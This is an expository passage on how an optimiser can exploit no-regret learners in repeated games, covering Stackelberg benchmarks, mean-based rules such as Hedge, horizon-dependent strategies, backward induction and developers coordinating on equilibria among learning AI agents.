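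### Opponents who know how a player learns

Safeguards limit regret, but an opponent can profit even from a learner whose regret stays low. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study two players who repeat a game for T rounds. The learner uses a no-regret rule, and the optimiser knows this and plans ahead.

Their benchmark is the Stackelberg equilibrium of the one-round game. The optimiser publicly commits to a mixed strategy, and the learner then chooses a best response, breaking ties in the optimiser's favour. The Stackelberg loss is the lowest expected loss the optimiser can achieve this way.

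In Shapley's version of rock-paper-scissors, a player's loss is 0 for a win and 1 for a defeat or a tie. If the optimiser plays rock with probability 0.51 and scissors with probability 0.49, the learner's best response is paper. The optimiser then wins whenever it plays scissors, so its expected loss is 0.51. It can bring this loss arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg loss of 1/2 by mixing the two symbols more evenly. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, both players mix evenly over all three symbols and each has an expected loss of 2/3.

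#### What follows from knowing that the learner has no regret

Deng and colleagues prove that the optimiser can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg loss per round against every no-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. The optimiser repeats one mixed strategy that makes a single response strictly best. Any other response adds to the learner's regret, so the learner can choose one in only a vanishing share of the rounds. The optimiser must know the learner's payoffs, but not the learner's exact rule or the horizon.

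In three cases the optimiser cannot do noticeably better than this:

- **The game is zero-sum.** The learner's guarantee then keeps the optimiser at the value of the game.
- **The learner has no swap regret.** Swap regret compares the learner with every rule of the form "whenever I played b, I should have played φ(b)". If it is small, then in the rounds where the learner played b, b was close to a best response to the optimiser's average play in those rounds. In each such group of rounds, the optimiser therefore does no better than in a Stackelberg equilibrium.
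- **The learner has only two actions.** The gain from exchanging the two is the sum of the gains from always playing the first and always playing the second, so low external regret implies low swap regret.

#### What follows from knowing the kind of rule

With three or more actions, the optimiser may be able to beat the Stackelberg loss if the learner is mean-based. A mean-based learner rarely plays an action whose total past loss is clearly higher than another's. Hedge, Exp3 and several other common algorithms are mean-based. To predict such a learner, the optimiser only has to keep a running total of the loss for each of the learner's actions.

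In Shapley's game, suppose the optimiser has played rock most often, so the learner is playing paper. The optimiser now plays scissors two-thirds of the time and rock one-third, until it has played scissors as often as rock. The learner then switches to rock, which beats scissors, and the optimiser plays paper two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third. When paper catches up with scissors, the learner switches to scissors, and the optimiser plays rock two-thirds of the time and paper one-third.

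Except in a few rounds around each change, the optimiser wins two-thirds of the time, so its average loss is 1/3. The learner loses 2/3 per round but has almost no regret, because the optimiser plays each symbol equally often over a full cycle and any fixed symbol would also have lost 2/3. The average play is even close to a CCE. The problem shows up only in swap regret. If the learner had played rock whenever it played paper, and made the matching changes for the other symbols, it would have lost only 1/3 per round.

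The optimiser cannot improve on this cycle. Some symbol makes up at least a third of the optimiser's play, so a learner without regret must win at least a third of the time. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) extends this reasoning to any two-player game with a linear program, which finds the optimiser's best result among all joint distributions in which the learner gains nothing by committing to a fixed action. In every game, the optimiser can achieve this result against some no-regret rule, but in some games it cannot do so against mean-based learners.

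#### What follows from knowing the end date

Deng and colleagues use an example that relies on T to prove that the optimiser can beat the Stackelberg loss. The table shows a version with losses in [0,1]. The optimiser chooses the row, and its loss is listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.5, 0.45 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| **Bottom** | 0.5, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0.5 |

The optimiser wants to reach (bottom, right), but a learner who expects bottom more than half the time prefers middle, so the Stackelberg loss is 0.5. With T = 10,000, the optimiser can do better by playing top for the first half of the game and bottom for the second.

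1. Against top, left is slightly better than right, so the learner settles on left. After 5,000 rounds, left's total loss is 250 lower than right's.
2. Against bottom, left loses this lead at a rate of 0.5 per round. After about 500 rounds the learner moves to right, and the optimiser loses nothing from then on.
3. Middle never loses against bottom, and its total catches up with right's just as the game ends.

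If the learner uses Hedge tuned to T, the optimiser's average loss is about 0.30. The optimiser's plan depends on when play ends. If play stops after 5,000 rounds, the optimiser's average loss is 0.55. If play continues to round 20,000 and the optimiser stays with bottom, the learner moves to middle and the optimiser's average loss rises to 0.65. To repeat the plan, the optimiser would have to play top for 45,000 rounds before left again had the lowest cumulative loss for the learner.

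Keeping T secret would defeat this plan but would not prevent the cycle in Shapley's game. *Mean-based algorithms* (Durmann and Kleber, 2026) shows that learners who do not know the horizon can be mean-based too. After 10,000 rounds, a learner using the paper's version of Hedge with a falling rate gives a probability of at most 0.047 to any action whose average loss exceeds another's by more than 0.047. As such a learner reacts more and more slowly, the optimiser can lengthen the cycle. If the optimiser plays the catching-up symbol 65% of the time instead of two-thirds, each phase lasts about a sixth longer than the one before. The optimiser's average loss then approaches 0.35, even though the optimiser does not know T.

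| What the optimiser knows | What the optimiser can do |
|---|---|
| The learner's payoffs, and that the learner has no regret | Get close to the Stackelberg loss with one fixed mixed strategy |
| Also that the learner is mean-based | Beat the Stackelberg loss in some games by repeating a cycle |
| Also the end date | Beat it in some games with a single well-timed change |

Most of the danger therefore comes from the learner's predictable rule and public payoffs, and the end date adds to it only in some games. Private payoffs give some protection. Brown and colleagues show that an optimiser who does not know the game can still find the Stackelberg strategy by playing against a no-regret learner, whenever best-response queries are enough to find it. But this may take a number of rounds exponential in the number of queries. For one family of games, the optimiser needs a number of rounds polynomial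 in the number of actions against a no-swap-regret learner, but exponential against a mean-based learner.

The optimiser also has less power against several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) contains a game with two learners in which the optimiser does strictly worse than in a Stackelberg equilibrium. The optimiser can still guarantee a weaker benchmark, in which the learners respond to the commitment with a correlated equilibrium.

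#### Whether the learner is worse off

An optimiser can gain without the learner losing. In the game with the fixed end date, Hedge's regret is only about 14, and its average loss is 0.501, almost the same as in the Stackelberg equilibrium. Durmann and Kleber prove that no mean-based learner has regret proportional to T in that game, and they call such learners "predictable" rather than exploitable. Being predictable resembles making a commitment, which can benefit both players.

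In Shapley's game, the cycle raises the learner's loss from about 1/2 under the Stackelberg strategy to 2/3. Durmann and Kleber also recount an auction result by Braverman and colleagues, in which the seller attracts a learning bidder with low prices and then raises them. The bidder keeps bidding high for a while because its past results were good.

### Backward induction

In classical game theory, a commonly known end date can change how people play from the first round. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each player loses 1/3 if both cooperate and 2/3 if both defect, while a lone defector loses 0 and a lone cooperator loses 1. In the last round, players have no later rounds to consider, so both defect. In the round before, cooperation cannot be rewarded in the last round, so both defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both players defect from round 1.

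This reasoning requires T to be common knowledge. To act on it in round 1, a player must be sure that the opponent will defect in round 2, and therefore that the opponent is sure about round 3, and so on up to round T. If both players know T but each doubts whether the other does, the reasoning may fail.

A no-regret learner never goes through these steps. Hedge updates using past losses and a learning rate, without beliefs about what the opponent knows or will do. It also defects, but only because the loss from defection has been lower by 1/3 in every round so far. If both players tune to 10,000 rounds, the probability of cooperating falls below 1% after about 590 rounds. If they tune to a million, this takes about 5,900 rounds. Announcing a later end date therefore prolongs cooperation at the start, but play doesn't change as the end approaches.

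The learner also does not consider how the opponent will react. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the learner defects, and then defects forever. A player who plans ahead would cooperate until the last round and lose about 1/3 per round. A Hedge learner starts with a 50% chance of defecting, so it soon triggers the opponent's permanent defection and ends up losing about 2/3 per round. Its regret stays low because defecting is the best reply to the moves the opponent actually made.

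The optimiser who switches from top to bottom at half-time does reason backwards from T, but this requires no common knowledge. The optimiser only needs to know T and be able to predict the learner.

### Choosing a learning rule as a move in a game

If opponents respond to a player's learning rule, choosing the rule is also a strategic decision. Brown and colleagues study two players who both use rules without swap regret. They find that in almost all games without a pure Nash equilibrium, in which neither player randomises, at least one player has reason to change. That player can reduce their total loss by an amount proportional to T by giving up learning and repeating their Stackelberg strategy. Matching pennies is an exception, because committing to a strategy gains nothing in a zero-sum game.

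A stronger regret guarantee can even be a disadvantage. Brown and colleagues describe games in which a player facing an opponent with no swap regret does at least as well with only low external regret as with a stronger guarantee, and sometimes better. The usual assumption that everyone adopts the same rule with the same settings may therefore fail even among well-informed players, because some may prefer a different rule when they know what the others are using.

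Developers of AI systems could face this kind of choice. Suppose several developers each deploy an agent that learns and acts on their behalf from then on, and each developer's payoff depends on all the agents' algorithms. The algorithms are in equilibrium if no developer would gain by deploying a different one, given the others' choices. There are usually many such equilibria. Agents from different equilibria may do badly together even if each behaves well among copies of itself, so developers cannot detect this problem by testing one agent in isolation.

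The developers can avoid such failures by coordinating before deployment. They could build a single agent together, or agree on a set of algorithms that follow a shared standard of fairness and punish departures from it. If this is too demanding, they could still agree on how their agents will bargain and form beliefs about each other's private information when the stakes are high.

A common horizon or learning rate would not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. The developers could determine it by agreeing on a target equilibrium, since every CCE is the long-run average of play under some set of no-regret rules. For example, they could pick the CCE with the lowest total loss, but to do so they would have to know both sides' payoffs, which uncoupled rules are designed to do without.
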